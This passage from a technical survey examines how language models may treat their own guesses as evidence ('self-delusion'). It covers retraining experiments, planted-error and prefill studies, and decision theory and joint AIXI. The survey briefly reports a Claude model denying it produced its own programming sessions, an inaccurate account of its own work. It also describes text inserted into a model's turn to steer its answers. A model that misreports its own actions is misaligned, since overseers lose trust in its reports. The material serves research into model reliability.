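The model now plays new games, trains on the ones it wins, and repeats the process. In the next round, it starts with a diamond in 1/3 of games and wins all of them. It starts with a heart in 2/3 and wins half of those, which is also 1/3 of all games. The probability of a diamond first, given a win, has risen to 1/2. From then on, each round doubles the odds of a diamond first.

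| Rounds of selecting wins | First card is a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In the first round, the model plays the first card worse but the later cards so much better that its win rate rises. A developer who looked only at the win rate would miss the error.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the game has a fixed starting state, a limited number of rounds, and finitely many states and actions. The proof also requires that the player see the full state and that success be a yes-or-no result that depends only on the final state and action. Finally, the initial policy must give every action some probability in every state, because the process can never find an action that the model never takes.

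For a game with one move, the proof is short. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, so after k rounds

P_k(a) ∝ P₀(a) × P(success | a)^k

All the probability eventually goes to the best actions. The proof for longer games works backwards from the last move, because earlier moves can only be judged correctly once the later ones are good. Convergence can be slow when actions are almost equally good. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, and both start at 50%, the better one reaches only about 76% after ten rounds. The theorem also assumes these probabilities are calculated exactly in each round, whereas a real model has to estimate them from a sample of games.

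The researchers then trained a model with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win against a random opponent, recorded 10,000 of its games, and trained it on those games. They then repeated these steps once. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The incoherence columns give the KL divergence between the model's moves with and without the request to win.

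| Model asked to win | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, first | Incoherence, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. The theorem only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the limit, so these results don't contradict it. But they support the claim about better play more than the claim about greater coherence.

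### Treating luck as skill

Asking for success causes another problem when the outcome depends partly on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies Decision Transformers, networks that learn to predict a player's next action from the situation and the total reward the player went on to receive. To get good play, a user enters a high reward.

In the gambling example, a safe action always earns 1. A gamble earns 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The training data contain both actions equally often. Among the records that end with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain a winning gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. The losing gambles don't affect its choice because none of them end with a reward of 1.

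Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of model can reliably reach a requested result if and only if the result carries no information about chance events beyond what the player's actions determine. A total reward usually fails this condition, but the average reward of a way of playing meets it. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups and trains the group labels to be useless for predicting the environment's next state while helping to predict the player's actions. It then replaces each record's reward with the average for its group and trains the model on those averages.

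In the gambling task, which also included a second losing gamble, ESPER always earned the maximum of 1, while the ordinary Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't help. One weakness of ESPER is that it needs a model that predicts the environment reasonably well.

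Repeatedly retraining the gambler on real results would also correct it. If the model plays, keeps only the games that earn exactly 1 and trains on them, its probability of gambling falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9, because half of the new gambles lose each time and are excluded.

A third remedy comes from control as inference, a theory that treats choosing actions as working out which actions a successful record would contain. Simply conditioning on success changes two things at once, the probabilities of the player's actions and the probabilities of the dice. The remedy lets only the action probabilities change and keeps the environment's probabilities at their true values. The policy it selects maximises

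average reward − KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

For a single choice, the two calculations are:

- conditioning on success: P(a) × average of exp(reward)
- keeping the true chances: P(a) × exp(average reward)

If the safe action and the gamble start out equally likely, conditioning gives the gamble a probability of 33%. Keeping the true chances lowers this to 3%, because the losses then count in full. Douglas and colleagues note that the usual reward tuning of language models is equivalent to keeping the true chances.

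### Retraining on unchecked text

All these uses of retraining depend on real results. If the two-box model instead writes whole games by itself, it will follow its choice with a prize in every game. Training on those games reinforces the model's prediction that its choices always win. This is the slower version of the error that Ortega and colleagues warned about.

A calculation by Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, makes the point precise. If a model trains on exact samples y from its own distribution, the expected gradient is

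Σ P(y) × ∇ log P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, then, such training neither corrects a delusion nor makes it worse.

In practice, training a model on its own outputs can make it more confident. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose. Accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident in fell from 87% to 80%. Most of the change came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling method that left out unlikely words. With exact sampling and one pass over each answer, the variety of its answers stayed the same for five rounds, though they ran this version only once.

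*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a similar effect in models trained on their own answers to add long numbers. Over further rounds of training, the models did worse on the sums they had initially got wrong, because they kept learning the wrong answers. They could still improve overall if the errors were rare enough.

Filtering a model's answers helps only if the filter adds outside information, as a program that checks sums does. The model's confidence in its own answers adds none. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, overconfidence increased, although they tested this in a single run.

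### What reinforcement learning does in large models

Reinforcement learning after pretraining resembles the remedy of Douglas and colleagues. A language model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can correct a false belief about a hidden fact only if the score depends on that fact. If a grader doesn't know who wrote a research paper, a wrong name stated confidently may score as well as the right one.

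Confident errors can become more common as a model goes through further training after pretraining. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed models through successive stages of this training. In one series based on Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 621 after the later stages. These counts don't show how many of the errors began with the model treating its own guess as evidence.

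To discount its own words, a model has to distinguish them from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that base models make little distinction, but that large models with further training are much more certain of the next word when they read their own text. In OLMo-3 32B, this difference appeared after training on example answers, though only for text marked as the assistant's. Training on preferences extended it to text not marked that way, and reinforcement learning widened it. Models can therefore learn to recognise their own text without being trained to do so. But the experiment measured only the models' certainty about the next word, not whether they gave less weight to claims in their own text.

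*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined language models in bandit games. When one action appeared many times in the record, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters chose it again 96% of the time, even if its rewards had been low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts reduced the copying but didn't remove it. Self-delusion would produce this copying, but so could simple imitation of a pattern.

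*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Models kept a running total over many turns, with errors planted in their earlier answers. Models that answered directly, even those with over 200 billion parameters, made more mistakes as the share of planted errors grew. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each answer afresh because the system deletes their earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first, so the improvement may come more from what the model reads than from how it was trained.

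Reasoning models are less robust to wrong drafts on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On ten competition problems, one wrong draft reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six percentage points across four sets of mathematics problems. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their performance. Most drafts came from other models, so the harm wasn't specific to a model's own text. Each question also contained enough information to determine its answer, so these experiments test self-delusion less directly than a game with a hidden prize does.

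Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in *Pigeonholing*. They inserted wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them, then asked the question again. After three such turns, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 correctly answered only 4% of a set of difficult four-option science questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on other questions left accuracy at 4%, while reinforcement learning with planted errors raised it to 34%. Across models and tasks, training with planted errors gave 43% higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors appeared as the model's own.

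This method is close to counterfactual teaching, since the context contains an answer the expert would not have given and the score depends on giving the right one. But if the planted answers are always wrong, the model can learn to avoid whatever it supposedly said before. Guessing among the three remaining options would score 33% on the science questions, almost exactly Gemma's score. A developer could check for this shortcut by planting correct answers as well.

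The training also did little to help models when they retried problems they had really got wrong. Nam and colleagues explain that it helps a model regain the accuracy it would have had without the bad context, but doesn't teach it to solve problems that were already too hard for it.

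## Testing whether a language model believes what it has just written

The training experiments with planted errors mostly measured accuracy, which doesn't show what a model believes about a fact it can't check. To detect self-delusion, a tester has to measure the belief, let the model write something about the fact, and measure the belief again.

### The before-and-after test

In the example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model has to say who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A tester could turn this into an experiment:

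1. Describe the paper to the model without settling who wrote it. Ask what name the library catalogue will show, and read off the probability of each name. Suppose Maxwell gets 30%.
2. Go back to the description, without the catalogue question, and let the model write a sentence naming the author. Do this many times and keep the runs in which it wrote "Maxwell".
3. In those runs, ask the catalogue question again in the same words.

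The model wrote "Maxwell" without access to the title page, so the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper should still be about 30%. But suppose writers in the training data attributed 90% of Maxwell's papers and 2% of other papers to Maxwell. If the model treats its own sentence as though one of these writers had written it, the probability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.014) = 95%.

The tester has to examine the runs in which the model writes "Maxwell" separately. In the other 72%, the same deluded model writes a different name, and its probability for Maxwell falls to 4%. Averaging over all runs would hide the error, because the average is still 30%.

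The question is about the catalogue because people who have just named an author rarely name a different one in the next sentence, even if they were unsure. A model that imitates them will repeat "Maxwell" if asked directly. Its prediction of a catalogue entry written by someone else is better evidence of what it believes.

The tester should also read the probabilities from the model's output rather than ask the model to describe its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about answers they would give, such as whether a number would be even. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

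Three controls help to explain any rise. In the first, the user names Maxwell. Users may know who wrote the paper, so a rise is reasonable, and its size shows how much weight the model gives such a claim from someone else. In the second, the tester draws a name at random and inserts it in the model's turn, as if the model had written it. In the third, the text includes a statement that a random device picked the name. An informed writer would be no more likely to write that statement if the name were correct than if it were wrong, so even a model that treats its output as an informed writer's has no reason to update.

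| Explanation | Model's own guess | Random name inserted in its turn | Name announced as random | User names the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It treats its output as an intervention | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | rises |
| Self-delusion | rises | rises | unchanged | rises |
| It favours any name in its context | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| The first estimate was too low | rises | unchanged | unchanged | rises |

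The cells show what should happen to the probability of the named author. The top row assumes that the model treats the inserted name as its own output. The tester can rule out a poor first estimate by inventing a paper and drawing its author at random from a list, because the correct probability is then known.

### Confidence in a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then asked for a final choice, and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". This prompt also gave advice from a fictitious second model or left the advice blank.

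When the advice was blank, seeing its own first answer gave the model no new information. When the researchers hid that answer, the model's average confidence in it was within 0.001 of the value given by Bayes' rule. When they showed it, the model's average confidence was 0.21 too high, and the model never changed its answer. An increase of that size would raise a starting confidence of 0.70 to 0.91, as much as would be justified if an independent source that is right about 81% of the time had given the same answer.

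A poor first estimate is unlikely to explain this, because Kumaran and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores to match the model's accuracy on 40,000 questions, and the scores didn't drift when they hid the answer. They also checked whether the model was blindly copying the answer it was shown, using the easier task of choosing the even number out of two. The model abandoned the displayed answer in only 8.8% of cases when it was the model's own, but in 74.5% when they had replaced it with the wrong one.

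The parity task can't show what a model does with a wrong guess about something it doesn't know. The main experiment also measured confidence through the model's own final answer, not through a forecast of something outside the conversation. Its result therefore fits self-delusion well, but a model that imitates people who stick to their answers would produce the same result. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer.

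Testing a model only by disagreeing with it can hide the excess weight it gives its own answers. With its answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule allows. With its answer visible, this overreaction partly cancelled the excess weight it gave that answer, and the model was overconfident by only 0.086.

### Errors that follow earlier errors

In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and on every turn the model had to add a new word's number to the total. They scored each addition separately, so adding correctly to a wrong total counted as correct. Errors planted in the history therefore couldn't lower later scores simply by being carried forward. The largest models without reasoning were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so conversation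 length didn't explain their decline either.

The model could see the dictionary throughout, so no fact about the numbers was hidden, and the errors could only be evidence about how careful the writer was. Suppose 99% of writers make errors on 1% of turns, and the other 1% make errors on half of them. Before seeing any work, a perfect predictor expects an error on the next turn with probability 1.5%. After seeing three errors in ten turns, it expects one with probability 46%. A model that predicts this writer's next answer will then make more errors itself, without believing anything false about the dictionary.

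Under this explanation, the model still infers a hidden cause, the writer's competence, from text in its own turn. But because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether errors the model chose itself would have a different effect. The result fits a broad version of self-delusion, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model believes its own guesses.

The Qwen3 models that showed no such decline didn't refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning, so they may have ignored their history rather than learned how much weight to give it. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and telling them to check their answers didn't remove it completely.

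*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that these tests also had no world outside the transcript. If an agent has changed a file by mistake, deleting the mistake from its history does not restore the file. A test on agents should therefore vary the agent's history and the state of the world separately.

### The same error in two speakers' turns

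In 2023, Muru Zhang and co-authors described "snowballing" hallucinations, in which a model makes a false statement and then continues in agreement with it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for the cause by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

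blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's turn) / P(correct | error in user's turn)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning, meaning they recovered from an error in their own turn only about a third as often as from the same error in the user's. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Conditioning could produce this gap. Chat models learn from conversations in which the assistant is usually right and users are sometimes wrong, so a claim is stronger evidence when it appears in the assistant's turn. But a model can calculate 1 + 1 without relying on what a previous speaker said. Adding the word "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could do the arithmetic but had continued the text without correcting the error.

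Imitation of consistent writers explains this better. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training examples. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contained none, while typical examples in two large sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

The comparison changes both who appears to have made the error and where it falls in the conversation. An error in the user's message is followed by a new turn, whereas an error in the model's reply leaves the model mid-turn, where a correction would interrupt the text. Tsui therefore attributes the gap to conversational role rather than authorship. When Tsui presented errors that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer in many of the other cases.

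### Repetition without belief

Agents often repeat an action that has just failed. Experiments on small models suggest that this is copying, although it resembles the bandit player becoming surer of an arm each time it pulls it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that rewriting the error message had almost no effect on whether a model repeated a failed call. A model weighing evidence about whether the call works should have responded to the message. Adding a second copy of the call to the transcript strengthened the tendency to repeat it by 3.33 natural-log units, a factor of about 28.

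*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small programming models. The models produced near-identical programs far more often when they could see their previous attempt than when they started over. Asking them to explain what went wrong reduced these repeats by about a third, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 6.1 percentage points lower with this method than when it tried again without seeing its previous attempt.

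A wrong draft can influence a model even after the model has rejected it. Cheng and colleagues gave models a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and compared solutions by the structure of their arithmetic. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote new solutions closer to it, even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. In runs where the model itself had judged the draft wrong, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their usual accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy. Belief in the draft can't explain errors that a model makes after rejecting it.

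### Getting lost in conversation

Self-delusion seems likely in long conversations, because the user's unstated wishes are hidden from the model. A model that answers too early has to guess at them, and might later treat its guess as something the user asked for. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared 15 models on six tasks. The models scored 39% lower on average when users revealed their requirements over several turns than when they gave them all at once. After making a mistake, the models tended not to recover.

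The cause is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. A method they aimed at that mismatch substantially reduced the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in conversation as they would if given the whole request at once, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. This shows that training can nearly eliminate the drop, but not what causes it.

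Spreading a request over several turns changes both when the information arrives and whose text is in the context. To separate these effects, a tester could keep every user turn but replace the model's premature answers with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did. If performance recovered, the model's own text would be responsible for the drop, but the tester would still have to determine whether the model believed that text or only copied it.

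### Whether models recognise inserted text

The control with an inserted name assumes that the model mistakes the name for its own output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games. They kept questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. Then they inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of the text came from someone else.

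Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective prompt, it identified 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning. But recognising inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Claude flagged the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. When they inserted an earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything, also in 28% of cases.

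An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the inserted text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they followed it. In one test, hidden formatting tags revealed which text had been inserted. A tester should therefore insert sentences that the same model wrote in other runs, and check the formatting. Asking the model whether it wrote the text isn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful programming sessions.

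Some models compare text with what they were about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone else had started the answer. It almost stopped reporting this when the researchers replaced its stored internal activity for the prompt with that from a prompt asking about haggis. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model makes this comparison when someone asks about the answer.

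*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in Claude models. A model denied intending the out-of-place word "bread" in its answer, but accepted it as intended if the researchers had added a representation of bread to its earlier activity.

This ability doesn't protect a model from self-delusion. When a model guesses "Maxwell", the name matches what it was about to write, so the comparison shows no mismatch. Recognising the sentence as its own could even make the model rely on it more. To avoid the error, the model also has to register that it was guessing when it wrote the sentence.

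### Replacing the reasoning before an action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. They paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the substituted reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that position.

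In a second experiment, they left the reasoning in place and added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. How often this changed the decision depended on the probability the model had been giving to the move it went on to make:

| Earlier probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
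| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself was not the main cause.

Another control is more relevant to self-delusion. When the added sentence supported the move the model already preferred, the average probability of that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989. The researchers had chosen this sentence to match the model's preference, so it contained no new information about the maze.

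The model nevertheless had good reason to follow text in its reasoning, because such text normally records the result of a calculation and training rewards acting on it. The whole maze was also visible, and the researchers measured which move the model chose, not what it believed about a hidden fact. The result is consistent with self-delusion, but also with a model that has learned to carry out its stated conclusions. Hiding a prize in the maze and asking the model to forecast what it will find would help to separate these explanations.

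### Reports mistaken for earlier commitments

The before-and-after test needs a first measurement before the model writes its guess, because asking afterwards what it believed at the start risks the error of deferred commitment. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Each model's transcript was the same in every run up to that point, so its internal state was also the same and could not contain a different choice each time. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across the ten options.

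Earlier researchers had asked such questions repeatedly and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. The answers drifted here too, even though there was no choice to remember. When the prompt stated a secret choice from the start, the drift almost disappeared, and the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

In another version, the experimenter let the models sample a choice and put it in the transcript. Their later answers matched it in about 99% of runs. The question was which option the model had chosen, and the transcript contained the answer, so the match is not evidence of self-delusion. The models' explanations also followed the sampled choice, so a plausible reason given afterwards doesn't show that the reason existed before the choice.

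The method for these measurements would suit the Maxwell test. The experimenter saved the model's state and asked each question in a separate copy, so no question affected the next.

The same work includes an experiment that comes close to the missing control. The models read an equipment log and a yes-or-no question about it. A random selector with no access to the log then chose which answer to report, and it chose the false one about 53% of the time. The experimenter did not put the selected answer back into the transcript and measure the model's belief again. A follow-up could do this with a log that leaves the answer uncertain, and tell the model in half the runs that the selector was random. This would show whether the model mistakes a random statement for an informed one.

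## Recognising when one's own output really is evidence

Some of a model's outputs are evidence about the world, though a blind guess is not evidence of the fact it concerns. Suppose an operator runs two copies of a model on separate machines and gives both the same prompt. Whatever leads one copy to answer "yes" probably affects the other too, so each answer is good evidence of the other. If a developer prevents self-delusion by treating every output as an intervention, the model will ignore this evidence.

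### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should use such evidence when it chooses what to do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent that takes an action a and then observes an outcome e. A hidden state s may influence both. The two main theories tell the agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ in how they calculate the probabilities:

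- evidential decision theory: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)
- causal decision theory: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The sums run over the hidden states. These are the two calculations from the barometer example, now used to make a decision.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and neither sees the other's choice. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent these payoffs:

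| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's probability that the copy cooperates. Under causal decision theory, p is the same for both actions, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is better by 1 whatever p is. Under evidential decision theory, the agent's action is evidence of what the copy will do. Since the copy will do the same as the agent, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.

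The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If it matches the agent's choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting has one of 3 − 2q, so an evidential agent cooperates when q is above 0.75. More generally, it cooperates if cooperating, rather than defecting, raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than 50 percentage points.

The causal calculation gives the wrong forecast here. An agent with p = 0.5 expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating, but every agent that cooperates with an exact copy gets 2.

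A causal graph can miss this correlation even without an intervention. Suppose the agent can read the program that it and its copy both run, but hasn't worked out what the program will do. The graph is agent's choice ← program → copy's choice. Observing the program blocks the only path, so d-separation implies that the agent's choice gives no further information about the copy's. But learning what the program does in one place also reveals what it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues say that causal graphs leave out this connection because it is logical rather than causal.

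### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept the correlation and still defect, because the agent's choice doesn't influence the copy's, and the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. On this view, the payoff of 2 shows that it is good to be the kind of agent whose copies cooperate, but not that cooperating brings about anything good.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. With these sums, the evidential recommendation holds if the predictor is right more than 50.05%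 of the time. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

Other cases seem to count against evidential decision theory. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent is deciding whether to pet a kitten, which it would enjoy. Since infected people pet kittens more often, petting is evidence of infection, and evidential decision theory recommends against it, even though refraining wouldn't cure an infection.

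The tickle defence is meant to rescue evidential decision theory from such cases. According to this defence, an agent that knows its own motives learns nothing more from its act. The parasite affects petting only through an urge to pet, and the agent can feel the urge before it decides. Suppose 20% of people are infected. Of these, 90% feel the urge, compared with 10% of uninfected people. People with the urge pet the kitten 80% of the time, and people without it do so 20% of the time.

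| What the agent knows | Infected, if it pets | Infected, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only its act | 42% | 8% |
| Its act and its urge to pet | 69% | 69% |

Once the agent has noticed the urge to pet the kitten, petting it gives no further evidence of infection, so evidential decision theory also recommends petting. In do-calculus terms, conditioning on the urge blocks the back-door path from petting to infection.

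The defence can fail when agents don't know themselves well enough. Suppose half of a developer's models cooperate in 90% of games and the other half in 10%, and each model plays against a copy of itself, with a separate random draw deciding each player's choice. A model that knows it is a 90% cooperator learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, because the draws are independent. A model that doesn't know which kind it is starts with a probability of 0.5 that its copy will cooperate. If it then cooperates, it should raise this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Real models may often be in this position, since Binder and colleagues found them poor at predicting their own answers.

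An agent and its exact, deterministic copy have the same motives. The agent may know all of these motives without having worked out the decision they lead to. In that case, it still learns something new about the copy from its own choice.

### Decisions in sequence

Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. They found two natural versions of evidential decision theory but only one of causal decision theory. The versions differ in the probabilities they give the hidden state when predicting the next observation:

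| Version | Probability of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(s \| history, next action) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s \| history, next action, plan for all later situations) |
| Causal | P(s \| history) |

A policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. A causal agent could also intervene on its whole plan, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same predictions as intervening on one action at a time, because later interventions provide no evidence about earlier observations.

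They programmed all three agents and compared their decisions:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
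| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten with a doctor available | sees doctor, doesn't pet | avoids doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract will then cause the predictor to fill the closed box. An evidential agent expects to take one box anyway, so it declines the contract and keeps the $300,000. It also refuses to look inside the closed box, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents.

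The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. A policy-evidential agent notes at the start that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as evidence that it is healthy, so it avoids the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count that evidence until it meets a kitten.

An agent that treats its plans as evidence could change its beliefs about the world by changing its plan. For example, a policy-evidential agent that dislikes rain could plan to do something very improbable whenever it rains, which makes histories with rain less likely given its plan. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans fail a consistency requirement, because if it did rain, the improbable action would usually not be the best one and the agent wouldn't carry it out.

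The causal version treats only the next action as an intervention. It conditions on past actions as evidence, like the rest of the history. If such an agent played the five-armed bandit with probabilities learned from the expert, it would correctly predict its first reward but then fall into self-delusion. An agent that follows the Bayesian control rule would not. Past actions are real evidence if the agent's model is accurate about the agent itself, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

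### Joint AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It predicts only its observations and rewards, together called percepts, and treats its actions as inputs from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which uses one distribution to predict both actions and percepts, much as a language model predicts every token in a transcript.

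Let wᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and νᵢ(h, a) the probability it gives to the whole history h followed by the next action a. Joint AIXI's updated weight is

wᵢ(h, a) ∝ wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a)

A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it predicts the agent's own actions well, even if it predicts the percepts badly. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every percept correctly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. A second gives each action a probability of 0.9 and each percept 0.8. The second gains on the first by a factor of 0.72/0.5 = 1.44 per round. If the two start with equal weight, the second leads by 38 to 1 after ten rounds. If only the percepts counted, the first would lead by 9 to 1.

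This advantage need not last, because the full set of hypotheses also contains one that combines the better account of the actions with the better account of the percepts, and it will overtake both. A lasting failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that such a sequence exists, even in an environment where each reward equals the action before it. When the actions follow this infinite sequence of zeros and ones, the total probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero, while the total under ordinary AIXI's distribution stays above a fixed positive number.

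Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter could find few useful guarantees about its behaviour, so the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. They don't show that joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence itself.

Some programs stop producing output, so the distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Normalisation is a small change that rescales them to add up to one. For example, if 0 has a probability of 0.1 and 1 has a probability of 0.3, the rescaled values are 0.25 and 0.75. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this change, the probability of the correct next percept approaches one in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but this is an open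 question. They also leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions.

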